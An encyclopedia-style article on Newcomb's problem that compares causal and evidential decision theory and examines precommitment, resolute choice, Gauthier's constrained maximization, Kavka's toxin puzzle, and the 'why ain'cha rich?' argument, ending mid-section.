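# Precommitment and resolute choice as responses to Newcomb's problem

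## What changes in Newcomb's problem if you can commit yourself in advance?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure of the outcome. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. An agent chooses between two options after someone has predicted her choice and arranged the rewards accordingly. Two principles that normally favor the same option favor opposite options in this case.

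Much of the later debate is about timing. An agent who hears of the problem before the prediction is made has an excellent reason to make sure she will take only one box. She might precommit, which means removing her power to do anything else. Or she might form a resolution and keep it, which the philosopher Edward McClennen called resolute choice. Philosophers disagree about what either possibility shows about the rational choice once the prediction has been made.

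### The problem and the two theories

An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor examined her and forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. Nobody can change the contents now. The agent knows all of this, and also that the predictor is right 99% of the time about one-boxers and two-boxers alike. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) states some further conditions that most authors leave tacit: she cares only about the money, each extra dollar is worth as much to her as the last, and she has plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes.

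| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| She one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

According to evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome if she performed it. According to causal decision theory (CDT), she should choose the act with the best expected effects. Both have her multiply the value of each possible outcome by a probability and add up the results. On Meacham's (2010) account in *Binding and Its Consequences*, they differ only in which probability they use. EDT uses the probability of the outcome given that she performs the act. CDT uses the probability the outcome would have if she performed it, so anything she cannot influence keeps the same probability whichever act she considers.

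The expected-value argument for one-boxing uses the evidential probabilities. Given that she one-boxes, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full, so her expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that she two-boxes, it is 99% likely to be empty, so her expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

The argument for two-boxing needs no probabilities. The opaque box is either full or empty, and her choice cannot change that. If it is full, two-boxing gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, two-boxing gets her $1,000 instead of nothing. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in either case, so it *dominates* one-boxing. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, quotes a version without boxes by the philosopher James Joyce. On Monday a rich psychologist stops you on the way to the bank and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday,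 he put a million dollars in your account if he predicted that you would refuse the bill, and nothing if he predicted that you would take it. In this version, it is hard to see how refusing could increase your balance. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds an imaginary friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants you to do well. She would advise you to take both boxes whatever she saw.

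### Before the prediction

Suppose the agent learns a week in advance that she will face the boxes. The predictor has not yet examined her, and someone offers her a pill. If she swallows it, she will take only the opaque box when the time comes, whatever she is thinking then. Taking the pill is a case of binding, which means irrevocably fixing one's later conduct so that no decision is left to make.

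Suppose that she follows CDT and knows it. Without the pill she will two-box, because CDT requires that at the boxes, and with the pill she will one-box. Either way, the predictor will very probably foresee her choice. Taking the pill therefore *causes* a favourable prediction, which her choice at the boxes could never do. The causal expected value of taking it is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Declining it is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. The evidential argument uses the same sums, but here they measure expected effects, so a causal decision theorist can accept them. She should take the pill. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, calls this much uncontroversial, and neither side of the main dispute has a reason to object.

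The conclusion does not depend on a nearly infallible predictor. Let R be the predictor's accuracy. Binding herself to one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × R. Staying unbound, and so two-boxing later, is worth $1,000,000 × (1 − R) + $1,000. The first sum is larger when

2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, that is, when R > 0.5005.

A predictor who beats a coin toss by just over a twentieth of a percentage point is therefore accurate enough for CDT to favour committing to one-boxing. Neal derives the same threshold for EDT to favour one-boxing in the ordinary problem. The thresholds match because CDT and EDT use the same probabilities when the correlation between act and prediction runs entirely through the act's effects.

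Subtracting one sum from the other gives the most she should pay for the pill, $2,000,000 × R − $1,001,000.

| Accuracy | Value if bound to one-boxing | Value if unbound (she two-boxes) | Most she should pay to be bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 | $0 |
| 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 | $199,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 | $799,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 | $979,000 |

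The $979,000 in the last row is a startling price for a pill that only stops her from taking $1,000. The figure assumes that every dollar counts equally, though paying that much would ruin her in the one case in a hundred where the predictor errs and the box is empty. A follower of EDT would pay nothing for the same pill, because she expects to one-box anyway.

Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were only 60% accurate, but Neal, himself a two-boxer, thinks many people would still take one. So there is disagreement even about what people's intuitions are when they face the boxes. The case for binding yourself a week earlier is as solid at 60% accuracy as at 99%, although the expected gain is smaller.

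Precommitment helps only if it affects the prediction, so binding yourself before the boxes are filled may not be early enough. In Neal's version, the predictor examines the agent, makes the forecast and fills the boxes before she starts to deliberate. Neal insists on this order because earlier deliberation might itself influence the forecast. Swallowing a pill to bind herself does her no good if she does it after the examination and the predictor could not have foreseen it, even if the boxes are still empty. In Meacham's version, the predictor makes the forecast before the agent is born. Nothing she does can influence it, so under CDT she never has a reason to bind herself to one-boxing. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) concludes that the plan CDT favours "in advance" depends on which moment counts as in advance. If the agent could somehow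 adjust her own genes before her birth, CDT would favour one-boxing from that earlier point.

### After the prediction

Let p be the probability the agent gives to the opaque box being full. Under CDT that probability is the same for both acts, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of p.

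This holds whether or not the agent prepared. Someone who took the pill in time can be 99% confident that the million is there, so for her the expected value of one-boxing is $990,000 and that of two-boxing would be $991,000. Someone who knows that she is an unprepared follower of CDT puts the chance of a full box at 1%, and for her the figures are $10,000 and $11,000. The agent who took the pill is far better off, and a week ago she would have paid $979,000 for it. Yet if somebody now offered her an antidote that the predictor could not have foreseen, under CDT she should be willing to pay up to $1,000 to undo the pill's effect.

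*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) shows that binding can be indispensable even to an agent who keeps the same values and remains perfectly rational throughout. The paper contrasts this with the case of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew that the Sirens' song would distort what he wanted. Shifts in desire like his are the usual reason people regret their precautions. The paper's examples involve infinite series of offers, but Newcomb's problem also involves an agent whose values stay the same. She wants money as much after the prediction as before it, and she has not forgotten anything or given in to temptation. The only relevant change is in what she can still bring about.

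Her choice can thus be judged *ex ante*, by the plan that was best before the prediction, or *ex post*, by what is best at the time of acting. One-boxing wins by $979,000 on the first standard, and two-boxing wins by $1,000 on the second. Both figures are correct. They differ because the ex ante calculation lets the prediction vary with the agent's commitment, while the ex post calculation holds the prediction fixed and varies only the act. Greene diagnoses the whole dispute over Newcomb's problem in a similar way, by asking what an experimenter would vary. An experimenter who varied people's acts and controlled for everything those acts cannot cause would find that two-boxing always pays more. One who varied the decision theory that people follow, and let the predictor respond to it, would find that one-boxers end up far richer.

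By the time the agent reaches the boxes, the prediction has been made, favourable or not, and the most her choice can add is the $1,000 in front of her. The $979,000 is no longer on offer, so a defender of one-boxing cannot rely only on its being much larger than $1,000. The defender has to argue that the ex ante standard, which suited the time before the prediction, still has authority at the boxes.

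### Two senses of binding

So far, the agent has committed by taking a pill. People who say that a rational agent would "commit" to one-boxing often mean something more ordinary, such as making up one's mind and sticking to it. Meacham distinguishes these two kinds of commitment.

Binding can be represented as an extra option in a decision tree, where each fork is a choice and each tip is a final outcome. An agent who can bind herself has additional branches at every fork, one for each complete strategy she might follow. Each of these branches skips the later forks and leads straight to the outcome that the strategy would have produced. Taking the pill is one such branch.

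Binding yourself can also mean having extra willpower. On this reading the decision tree doesn't change, and the agent still has both options when she reaches the boxes. She differs from other agents in her character, since she always does what she plans to do.

Binding herself helps a follower of CDT when she has an extra option, such as the pill, because she can use it and still obey CDT at every choice she makes. Her only choice is whether to take the pill, and taking it has the best expected effects. With willpower alone, Meacham argues, she does exactly as well as an agent who has none. If she plans to two-box, she gets the $1,000 she would have got anyway. If she plans to one-box and succeeds when both boxes are truly available to her, she has chosen an act that CDT forbids, so she was not a consistent follower of CDT.

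To tell whether precommitment gives an agent an extra option in a given story, it is useful to ask whether she still has a decision to make when she reaches the boxes. She can bind herself by psychological means as well as external ones. Arntzenius and colleagues, causal decision theorists who think that rational people should welcome the power to bind themselves, allow that this power might consist in forming a plan and causing oneself to become someone who will follow it unreflectively. That is still an extra option, because once it has worked there is nothing left to reconsider. They argue that a plan the agent can revoke does not help her at all in their central example, since when the time comes to deviate she will have as strong a reason to do so as if she had never planned. Meacham notes that one might redescribe a person of iron will as having picked, when planning, an act that leads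 directly to the outcome, in which case she too has an extra option.

### One-boxing without deciding to

Schwarz argues that the woman who took the pill has in effect turned her future self into an automaton. Her future self takes only the opaque box because she is carrying out an instruction, not because she has weighed her information and goals. On this view, a rational agent may well end up one-boxing, although no agent can rationally *decide* to one-box.

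This considerably weakens a popular argument for one-boxing. Schwarz reports that when he taught the problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers used EDT's reasoning. They argued that committing to one-boxing makes it likely that the million is in the box. Two-boxers accept that this is true for a forewarned agent who has a pill that commits her to one-boxing, but it only supports taking the pill. To conclude that one should leave the $1,000 behind when free to take it, the students need a further premise linking the merits of committing to an act to the merits of the act itself.

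Some causal decision theorists reject that premise even when the later act is free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes an agent who cultivates a disposition to one-box. The disposition prompts a favourable prediction and later leads the agent to one-box, an act that is "still freely chosen". A defender of CDT can then hold that cultivating the disposition was rational but acting on it is irrational. Schwarz's automaton escapes that criticism only because she makes no choice at the boxes. In both cases, the agent's rational choice was the one she made beforehand.

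The pill leaves the problem unsolved for two agents. The first is forewarned but cannot bind herself. She can resolve to one-box, but she will still be free to abandon that resolution when she reaches the boxes. McClennen's resolute choice addresses this situation. If she abandons her resolution and ends up poor, we can also ask whether to blame her decision theory or merely her lack of a pill. The second is the agent in Nozick's original story, who first hears of the predictor when the boxes are already in front of her. She made no plan, and it is unclear why the plan she would have made should matter now.

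## Is it rational to keep a resolution to one-box after the prediction has been made?

Suppose the agent hears of the problem a week ahead, but nobody offers her a pill. She could still try to resolve to take only the opaque box. But if she follows CDT, she already knows that she will two-box when the time comes, and it is hard to see how she could sincerely resolve to do something she is sure she won't do. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen argued that a rational agent can form such a resolution and keep it.

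### From bargains to boxes

Gauthier originally wrote about agreements, and wanted to show that people who care only about their own ends still have reason to keep their word. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) uses one of his favourite examples, adapted from David Hume. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's the week after, and both do better if they harvest together. The neighbour will help him if she expects help in return. Once his own crops are in, though, helping her would be work with no benefit to him. He is about to sell the farm and retire to Florida, so his reputation doesn't matter. If he judges each act only by its consequences, he won't help. She knows this, so she leaves him to harvest alone.

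The farmer is a straightforward maximizer, an agent who always chooses the act with the highest expected utility at the time. In his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier compared such agents with constrained maximizers, who act on the disposition that it was best to adopt even when another act would now yield more utility. He assumed that both are transparent, meaning that other people can reliably detect their dispositions. People then offer constrained maximizers bargains that they refuse to offer straightforward maximizers, and constrained maximizers gain more from these bargains than they lose by keeping their word. Gauthier counted a disposition as rational if and only if someone who holds it can expect her choices to yield at least as much utility as they would under any other disposition. Constrained maximization meets this condition. He then argued that an act that expresses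 a rational disposition is itself rational, and this step has drawn most of the criticism. On this view, the farmer should return the help even though he no longer gains anything by doing so.

A case in Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* connects these bargains to Newcomb's problem. A man's car breaks down in the desert. The only other driver nearby would take him home for a reward, but the man can't pay until he gets there, and he can't lie convincingly. If he is a straightforward maximizer, he will have no reason to pay once he is home. The driver can tell this and leaves without him. In *Rationality and Success*, Greene (2013) suggests values of $1,000 for the reward and $1,000,000 for rescue, with a 90% chance of rescue for a man who would pay and 10% for a man who would not. The man who would pay can then expect 0.9 × $999,000 = $899,100, and the other 0.1 × $1,000,000 =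 $100,000.

Greene argues that the hitchhiker faces an open Newcomb problem, the variant in which the agent sees what the opaque box contains before choosing. In an open form of Joyce's bank-account version, you would check your balance on your phone before answering the psychologist. When the hitchhiker reaches home, he likewise knows that the forecast was favourable and only has to decide whether to give up $1,000. Greene thinks such problems are common, since people who grant tenure, parole or a security clearance also act on forecasts of what someone will do afterwards.

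On this account, being transparent means being predictable. A stranger who sees that the hitchhiker honestly intends to pay, but expects him to change his mind, has no reason to stop. The intention matters only as evidence of what the hitchhiker will do, which is the kind of evidence Newcomb's predictor needs too. The case also shows how Gauthier's argument differs from EDT's. Once you have seen your balance, refusing the $1,000 gives you no further evidence about it, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking the money. A hitchhiker who follows EDT, like one who follows CDT, is therefore probably left in the desert.

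Gauthier's *In the Neighbourhood of the Newcomb-Predictor* (1989) later generalized the idea beyond bargains. As Greene restates it, an agent should perform an act if, at some earlier time, following a plan that included the act maximized expected utility. The best plan is to one-box if that time is before the prediction, but to two-box if it is a minute after, in which case the principle adds nothing to straightforward maximization. Greene objects that Gauthier never specified the time. For a forewarned agent, an obvious candidate is the moment she made her resolution, which McClennen's theory uses.

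### McClennen's three choosers

In his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen distinguished three ways of handling a plan that one will later have reason to drop. A myopic chooser adopts whatever plan looks best now and doesn't ask whether she will carry it out. A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices and considers only plans she will follow. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and follows it because she resolved to.

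Their results differ sharply if all three learn of Newcomb's problem a week ahead and the predictor is 99% accurate.

| Chooser | Her plan | What she does at the boxes | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | One-box | Two-boxes | $11,000 |
| Sophisticated, with no way to bind herself | Two-box | Two-boxes | $11,000 |
| Sophisticated, with a binding device at price *c* | Buy the device | One-boxes, because she must | $990,000 − *c* |
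| Resolute | One-box | One-boxes freely | $990,000 |

The myopic chooser gains nothing by intending to one-box, because the predictor forecasts her actual choice and she will end up taking both boxes. The sophisticated chooser foresees that she would do the same, so she will pay a lot for a pill that makes her one-box, if she can find one. The resolute chooser can one-box without buying a pill because she keeps her resolution.

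To keep her resolution, the resolute chooser has to reject a requirement that McClennen called separability. Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, explains it as the rule that the remainder of a plan is acceptable only if it would be acceptable as a new plan from that point on. By the causal argument, someone who came to the boxes with no earlier plan would take both, so separability requires an agent who resolved a week ago to one-box to take both as well. The myopic and sophisticated choosers respect this requirement, but each gives up something else. The myopic chooser abandons her plan although she has learned nothing unexpected. The sophisticated chooser would pick one-boxing if she could settle everything in a single decision, but she rejects the same plan when it takes two.

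McClennen argues for giving up separability on pragmatic grounds, because the resolute chooser does better by her own standards. He described his book as a defence of rationality as "a positive capacity, not a liability". An agent who has to spend resources protecting herself against her own future rationality is treating it as a liability.

The table applies McClennen's theory to a case that Greene worked out on his behalf. Greene describes a resolution as an anchor that the agent sets when she recognises the best plan, and derives one-boxing from it. McClennen himself discusses rewards for intending in a different case, Kavka's toxin puzzle. Verbeek reports that McClennen held resolute choice to be superior only where the earlier and the later self can agree about what is best. Piper, in *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, likewise describes a plan that the agent can defend both when she makes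 it and when she acts on it.

It is unclear whether the two selves agree in Newcomb's problem. The woman at the boxes is glad to be resolute rather than sophisticated, because it has probably made her a millionaire, but she also thinks she would gain nothing by leaving the $1,000 where it is. McClennen's condition supports one-boxing only if her judgment about the whole plan takes priority over her judgment about the remaining choice, and a two-boxer will reply that she can no longer choose the whole plan.

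Philosophers also dispute whether success can justify a rule of choice. Verbeek reports David Velleman's objection that finding the correct rule is a theoretical question, like finding out what is true, so choosing a rule because it gives good results begs the question. A pragmatist would deny that there is any further question beyond which rule gives good results. Greene defends the pragmatic side with an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails and win a prize if they match. Standard game theory has them pick at random and win half the time, but most people say "heads" and do much better. Schelling concluded that the best rule available is a rational one, whatever its rationale. I am not sure the example helps the resolute chooser much, since anyone who expects her partner to say "heads" also does best, at that moment, by saying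 it herself. Newcomb's problem is hard because the successful rule requires an act that is not the best one at the moment of choice.

### Rational to acquire, irrational to act on

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, rejects the inference from a rational disposition to a rational act. In one of his cases, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees that threats are now pointless and prepares to leave. While insane, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, and being insane is, for the moment, the best disposition he could have. On Gauthier's principle, burning the manuscripts is therefore rational too, even if it does nothing to persuade the robber. Parfit finds that very hard to believe, and concludes that it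 can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. Dean (1997), in *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, lists Holly Smith among several other philosophers who read Gauthier as arguing that acts are rational because the dispositions behind them are.

Chappell's *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* applies the objection to Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 envies the one-boxer's disposition rather than her choice. She wishes she had been disposed to one-box, so that the million would have been there, and had then unexpectedly taken both boxes.

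A defender of Gauthier can reply that Newcomb's predictor responds to a forecast of the very act in dispute, whereas the robber responds to the man's insanity, and the burnt manuscripts are a by-product. An agent can't plan to have the one-boxer's disposition and then take both boxes, because a predictor who is 99% accurate will usually predict this. One-boxing is therefore much less pointless than burning manuscripts. This doesn't fully answer Parfit, who can accept that the disposition and the act come together, and that having both is good, but still deny that each is therefore rational. He calls such acts the "unwelcome side-effects" of a useful disposition.

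Gauthier replies that this makes rational deliberation self-defeating. If an agent aims for her life to go well, it would be odd if deliberating correctly about that aim predictably made her life go worse. He admits that the position is consistent, but thinks we should prefer an account that avoids this result. He judges ways of deliberating by their overall effect, including the options they open up. For example, only someone who will return help can sincerely promise to return it. Her way of deliberating therefore lets her make a bargain that the straightforward maximizer cannot.

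Parfit doesn't regard the self-defeat as a defect. If a demon rewarded people for reasoning badly about what to believe, nobody would conclude that their reasoning was good. Gauthier thinks belief is different because beliefs can be judged by whether they are true, whereas actions have no comparable standard apart from the agent's aim. But Verbeek thinks the proper comparison is between having more true beliefs overall and having a life that goes better overall, and that the parallel between belief and action holds on that comparison.

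Another objection, which Dean attributes to Duncan MacIntosh, grants that acts inherit their rationality from dispositions but holds that once your partner has cooperated, the best disposition to have is straightforward maximization, so you should switch to it. The same reasoning would apply once the boxes are full. Dean answers that it would be perverse to call a policy wrong merely because the situation it was best for has arisen. A two-boxer will say that something else has changed, because the predictor has finished and the policy's only advantage was its influence on the predictor.

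### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, reduces the problem to forming an intention. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which would be in your account hours before you were due to drink. You may not use a hypnotist or side bets to help you form the intention. By the afternoon, drinking the toxin would only make you ill. If you realise this at midnight, you will struggle to form the intention.

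Kavka thought that drinking the toxin could not be rational. Gauthier thinks it is, and calls it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". If you could convince the billionaire by spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin, you would surely agree to do so for a million dollars. Making up your mind to drink gets you the same money without the unpleasant night. Gauthier has to stipulate that the billionaire accepts the straps as evidence of your intention. Kavka had assumed that binding yourself to drink would secure the money, but McClennen, whom Greene quotes, had already objected that it ensures only that you will drink, not that you *intend* to. If McClennen is right, then in Kavka's original story you can win the money by resolving to drink, but not just by binding yourself to do it.

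Gauthier's opponents reply that it is rational to decide to drink the toxin but not to go on and drink it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* reports that there is no wide agreement that on a plausible theory you should drink it, and many readers count this against resolute choice.

Greene, however, doubts that the verdict carries over to Newcomb's problem. The billionaire pays people for having an intention, while the predictor pays according to what it predicts they will do. A straightforward maximizer would like to have the intention at midnight and discard it afterwards, and Greene argues that discarding it doesn't make her any less likely to be paid. In Newcomb's problem, backing out does reduce her chance of being paid. The two cases are more alike if Gauthier is right that a clear-headed agent cannot intend what she believes it will be irrational to do, because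 then the billionaire also pays people who expect to follow through.

The puzzle also raises the question of whether an intention can supply a reason. The philosopher John Broome attacks the argument, as Greene quotes it, that intentions are reasons because our lives would go better if they were. That inference is suspect. Resolving to one-box adds nothing to what one-boxing will achieve at the time of choice, and if intending something created a reason to do it, people could give themselves reasons for any foolish act. Gauthier can accept the point about foolish acts. On his view, the reason to drink comes from the reasons for forming the intention, because intending and then drinking is better than doing neither, and a pointless intention has no such support. But on this view, a benefit the agent has already received still counts in favour of a present sacrifice, which is what the two-boxer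 denies.

### Gauthier's weaker test

Gauthier eventually gave up part of his view because of threats. Someone who threatens a costly retaliation may have good reason to expect the threat to work, but if it fails, carrying it out hurts her for no gain. Gauthier had once held that she should still carry it out, provided that the threat was worth making when she made it. In *Assure and Threaten* he withdraws this and argues that an agent should carry out a commitment only if she expects to do better by carrying it out than if she had never made it. The farmer who returns his neighbour's help meets this condition because he is still better off than if he had harvested alone, but carrying out a failed threat would leave the threatener worse off than if she had never made it.

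In the standard Newcomb problem, keeping the resolution passes the test. An agent facing the closed box can expect $990,000 if she one-boxes, compared with $11,000 if she had never made the resolution. Two-boxing now would pay slightly more, but Gauthier excludes it because it is incompatible with the resolution. Keeping the resolution also passes if the box is open and she sees the million, because she leaves with $1,000,000, far more than she could have expected without the resolution.

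If she sees that the box is empty, one-boxing gets her nothing, whereas without the resolution she would have had at least $1,000. Under the test, she is therefore no longer bound by the resolution and should take the $1,000. This result is sensible, but a rational agent who foresees it cannot sincerely resolve to one-box whatever she sees, only to one-box if the box is full.

Whether her conditional resolution is good enough depends on the predictor's rule for filling the box. If it fills the box for anyone who would leave the $1,000 on seeing the million, her resolution works. If it fills the box only for people who would leave the $1,000 in either case, she loses the million. Because she one-boxes if the box is full and two-boxes if it is empty, either prediction about her would come true, so knowing that the predictor is accurate doesn't tell us which it will make. Parfit's hitchhiker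 doesn't face this complication, because he has nobody to pay if nobody rescues him.

Gauthier discusses a similar difficulty with the farmers. Suppose that exchanging help has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to the first farmer and a 20% chance of being worth 0, while going without help is worth 5. The exchange is worth 6.4 on average, so he would like to promise his help. Under the weaker test, he will keep the promise only if the exchange turns out to be worth 8 to him. His neighbour gets 10 if he returns her help, 0 if he doesn't, and 9 if she never helps him. A promise that he will keep only 80% of the time is worth 8 to her on average, so she turns it down.

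His remedy is to apply the test to whole policies. Suppose an agent will face a hundred open boxes and a strict predictor who is 99% accurate. Always leaving the $1,000 has an expected value of $99,000,000, against $1,100,000 for always taking it. If one of the boxes turns out to be empty, she can leave the $1,000 beside it and still expect to be far better off than if she had never adopted the policy, so by this test she should leave it.

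Parfit gives a counterexample to a closely related version of Gauthier's view. A man on a desert island makes himself disposed to ignore all threats, to avoid becoming another man's slave, and this disposition once saves his life. Then the other man, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up unless the first man hands over a coconut. The disposition has done the first man more good than harm over his life, so on this version of the view he should refuse and die. Parfit sees no reason to be loyal to a disposition merely because it was useful in the past. The agent at the empty box could likewise ask why she should give up $1,000 out of loyalty to her disposition, though she has much less to lose.

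Parfit suggests that Gauthier should say instead that a disposition justifies an act only while having it still benefits the agent. That would save the man on the island, but it would also remove the case for keeping a resolution in a one-off Newcomb problem, since the resolution stops benefiting the agent once the predictor has made its forecast. Gauthier concedes that no account of reasons can guarantee an agent the best prospects as judged from every point in time.

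## Does it count against a theory that it fails only those who cannot bind themselves?

If the critics of resolute choice are right, a forewarned follower of CDT who has no pill to bind her will probably end up poor, whatever she resolved the week before. Her defenders can say that her theory is not at fault and that she lacked only a means of binding herself. Arntzenius and colleagues defend standard decision theory in this way, using a case in which the agent brings disaster on herself without any predictor.

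### Satan's Apple

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces: half the apple, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. He offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that he gets through them all within two minutes. In Meacham's version, each piece gives her utility equal to its size, so the whole apple is worth 1. She stays in the Garden of Eden if she takes only finitely many pieces, but if she takes infinitely many, God expels her and she loses 10.

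Eve believes that taking the first piece has no bearing on whether she takes the others. If she is going to take infinitely many others, refusing this one won't save her, and if she is going to take only finitely many, taking this one does no harm. Either way she gains 1/2 by taking it. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. She would have had 0 if she had refused every piece, and almost 1 if she had stopped after a hundred. Following either CDT or EDT results in her expulsion from the Garden, as long as she regards each choice as neither a cause of the others nor evidence about them.

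She could avoid this if she could bind herself, at the first offer, to stop after some finite number of pieces. No number is best, since one more is always better, but any large number would keep her in the Garden with most of the apple.

Arntzenius and colleagues refuse to call Eve irrational for her sequence of choices as a whole. They argue that an agent only ever faces particular decisions, so a norm that applied to whole sequences could not motivate her, and that she is beyond reproach if each of her choices is rational. To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with an infinite series of advisors in separate cubicles, one for each piece, who care only about her interests. Advisor 37 cannot influence the others, and his piece can only do her good, so he should tell her to take it, and every other advisor should do the same. On this view, people like Eve suffer "not for their irrationality,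 but for their inability to self bind".

Meacham generalizes the defence into what he calls the Binding Principle: if a counterintuitive result of a decision theory arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves, it is not a mark against the theory. Adam Elga, one of the three authors, pointed out to him that the principle needs a restriction. Without one, it would excuse a rule on which people should maximize expected utility if they can bind themselves and minimize it if they can't. Meacham suggests limiting the principle to rules that depend only on the agent's current beliefs, values and options.

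### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Meacham argues that anyone who accepts the Binding Principle has to give up two of the best replies to the "why ain'cha rich?" argument, which Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, call the best-known argument for EDT. It holds that a theory is at fault if its followers predictably end up poorer than others. In Ahmed and Price's version, as Weatherson (2024) sets it out in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, everyone can see beforehand that one-boxers get more on average than two-boxers. CDT therefore commits its followers to an option that foreseeably does worse, and it is rational to one-box.

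Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave what became the standard reply. If a good predictor richly rewards irrational behaviour that it foresees, irrational people will be rich, and their wealth is no sign of good judgment. Meacham finds this unsatisfying because it only shows that CDT is consistent. A follower of EDT will deny that an act which reliably comes with a million dollars is irrational. Greene adds that the predictor responds to what people will do, whether or not it is rational. A follower of CDT who expected to feel terrible about cheating his rescuer could rationally pay him, and he would get his lift home like anyone else who would pay.

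Causal decision theorists have a better reply if they can find cases in which followers of EDT also end up poor. Gibbard and Harper proposed the open Newcomb problem, in which EDT agrees with CDT that the agent should take both boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty. Only people who would leave the $1,000 whatever they saw in the boxes get rich.

Frank Arntzenius proposed another case in *No Regrets* (2007). The Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it.

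If you follow EDT and hear that you will win, you prefer to win $2 on the Red Sox rather than $1 on the Yankees. If you hear that you will lose, you prefer to lose $1 on the Red Sox rather than $2 on the Yankees. So you always bet on the Red Sox, and over ten games you can expect one win and nine losses, which leaves you $7 down. On Meacham's account, a follower of CDT ignores the announcement because it has no causal bearing on the game. She always bets on the Yankees, can expect nine wins and one loss, and finishes $7 up.

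If followers of each theory do worse somewhere, riches don't favour EDT.

### What binding does to the replies

Both replies fail if the Binding Principle is true, because a follower of EDT loses in these cases only if she cannot bind herself. Before the first announcement, betting on the Yankees every time has the higher evidential expected value, so she would bind herself to do that and finish $7 ahead. Before she sees into the boxes, she would likewise bind herself to one-boxing.

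*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs (2023)* gives expected payoffs for the open-box problem with a predictor who is 99% accurate. Followers of both theories can expect $11,000. If they could commit in advance to one-boxing whenever the box is full, they could expect $990,010. The last $10 comes from the one case in a hundred in which the box is empty and the agent is free to take the $1,000. Meacham's predictor is stricter, so his agent has to bind herself to leave the $1,000 even when the box is empty.

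A follower of CDT would also take either commitment if she could make it before the prediction. But if the prediction was made before she was born, binding herself can't affect it, so she has no reason to do so, and she takes both boxes and gets little money. A follower of EDT still has sufficient reason to bind herself, because doing so would be excellent evidence that the prediction was favourable.

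The table gives the typical results when the predictor is almost never wrong and made both Newcomb predictions before the agent's birth.

| Case | Follows CDT, cannot bind | Follows CDT, can bind | Follows EDT, cannot bind | Follows EDT, can bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Newcomb problem | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Open Newcomb problem | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
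| Ten bets on the Yankees or Red Sox | +$7 | +$7 | −$7 | +$7 |

Under the Binding Principle, neither of EDT's failures counts against it, because both disappear when the agent can bind herself. CDT's failure in the ordinary problem still counts against CDT. So although three causal decision theorists used the principle to defend standard theory, it gives EDT a stronger claim than CDT to make its followers rich.

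One might try to construct a case that defeats even a follower of EDT who can bind herself. Suppose she has always known what is in both boxes, so binding herself would never have been good news. She takes both boxes and ends up poor. Meacham replies that the "why ain'cha rich?" argument doesn't apply to her. The argument counts against a theory if its followers expect some act to make them rich and then don't do it. She has always believed that her opaque box is empty, so she never expected one-boxing to get her anything.

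### Fair comparisons

Defenders of EDT have also answered the betting case without mentioning binding. Ahmed and Price object that the example is subtly incoherent, drawing on Michael Dummett's discussion of when it is coherent to believe that a later act affects an earlier event. The set-up is delicate, since Meacham has to exclude anyone disposed to bet on the Red Sox if told she will win her bet and on the Yankees if told she will lose it. If the Yankees are going to win, neither prediction would be true.

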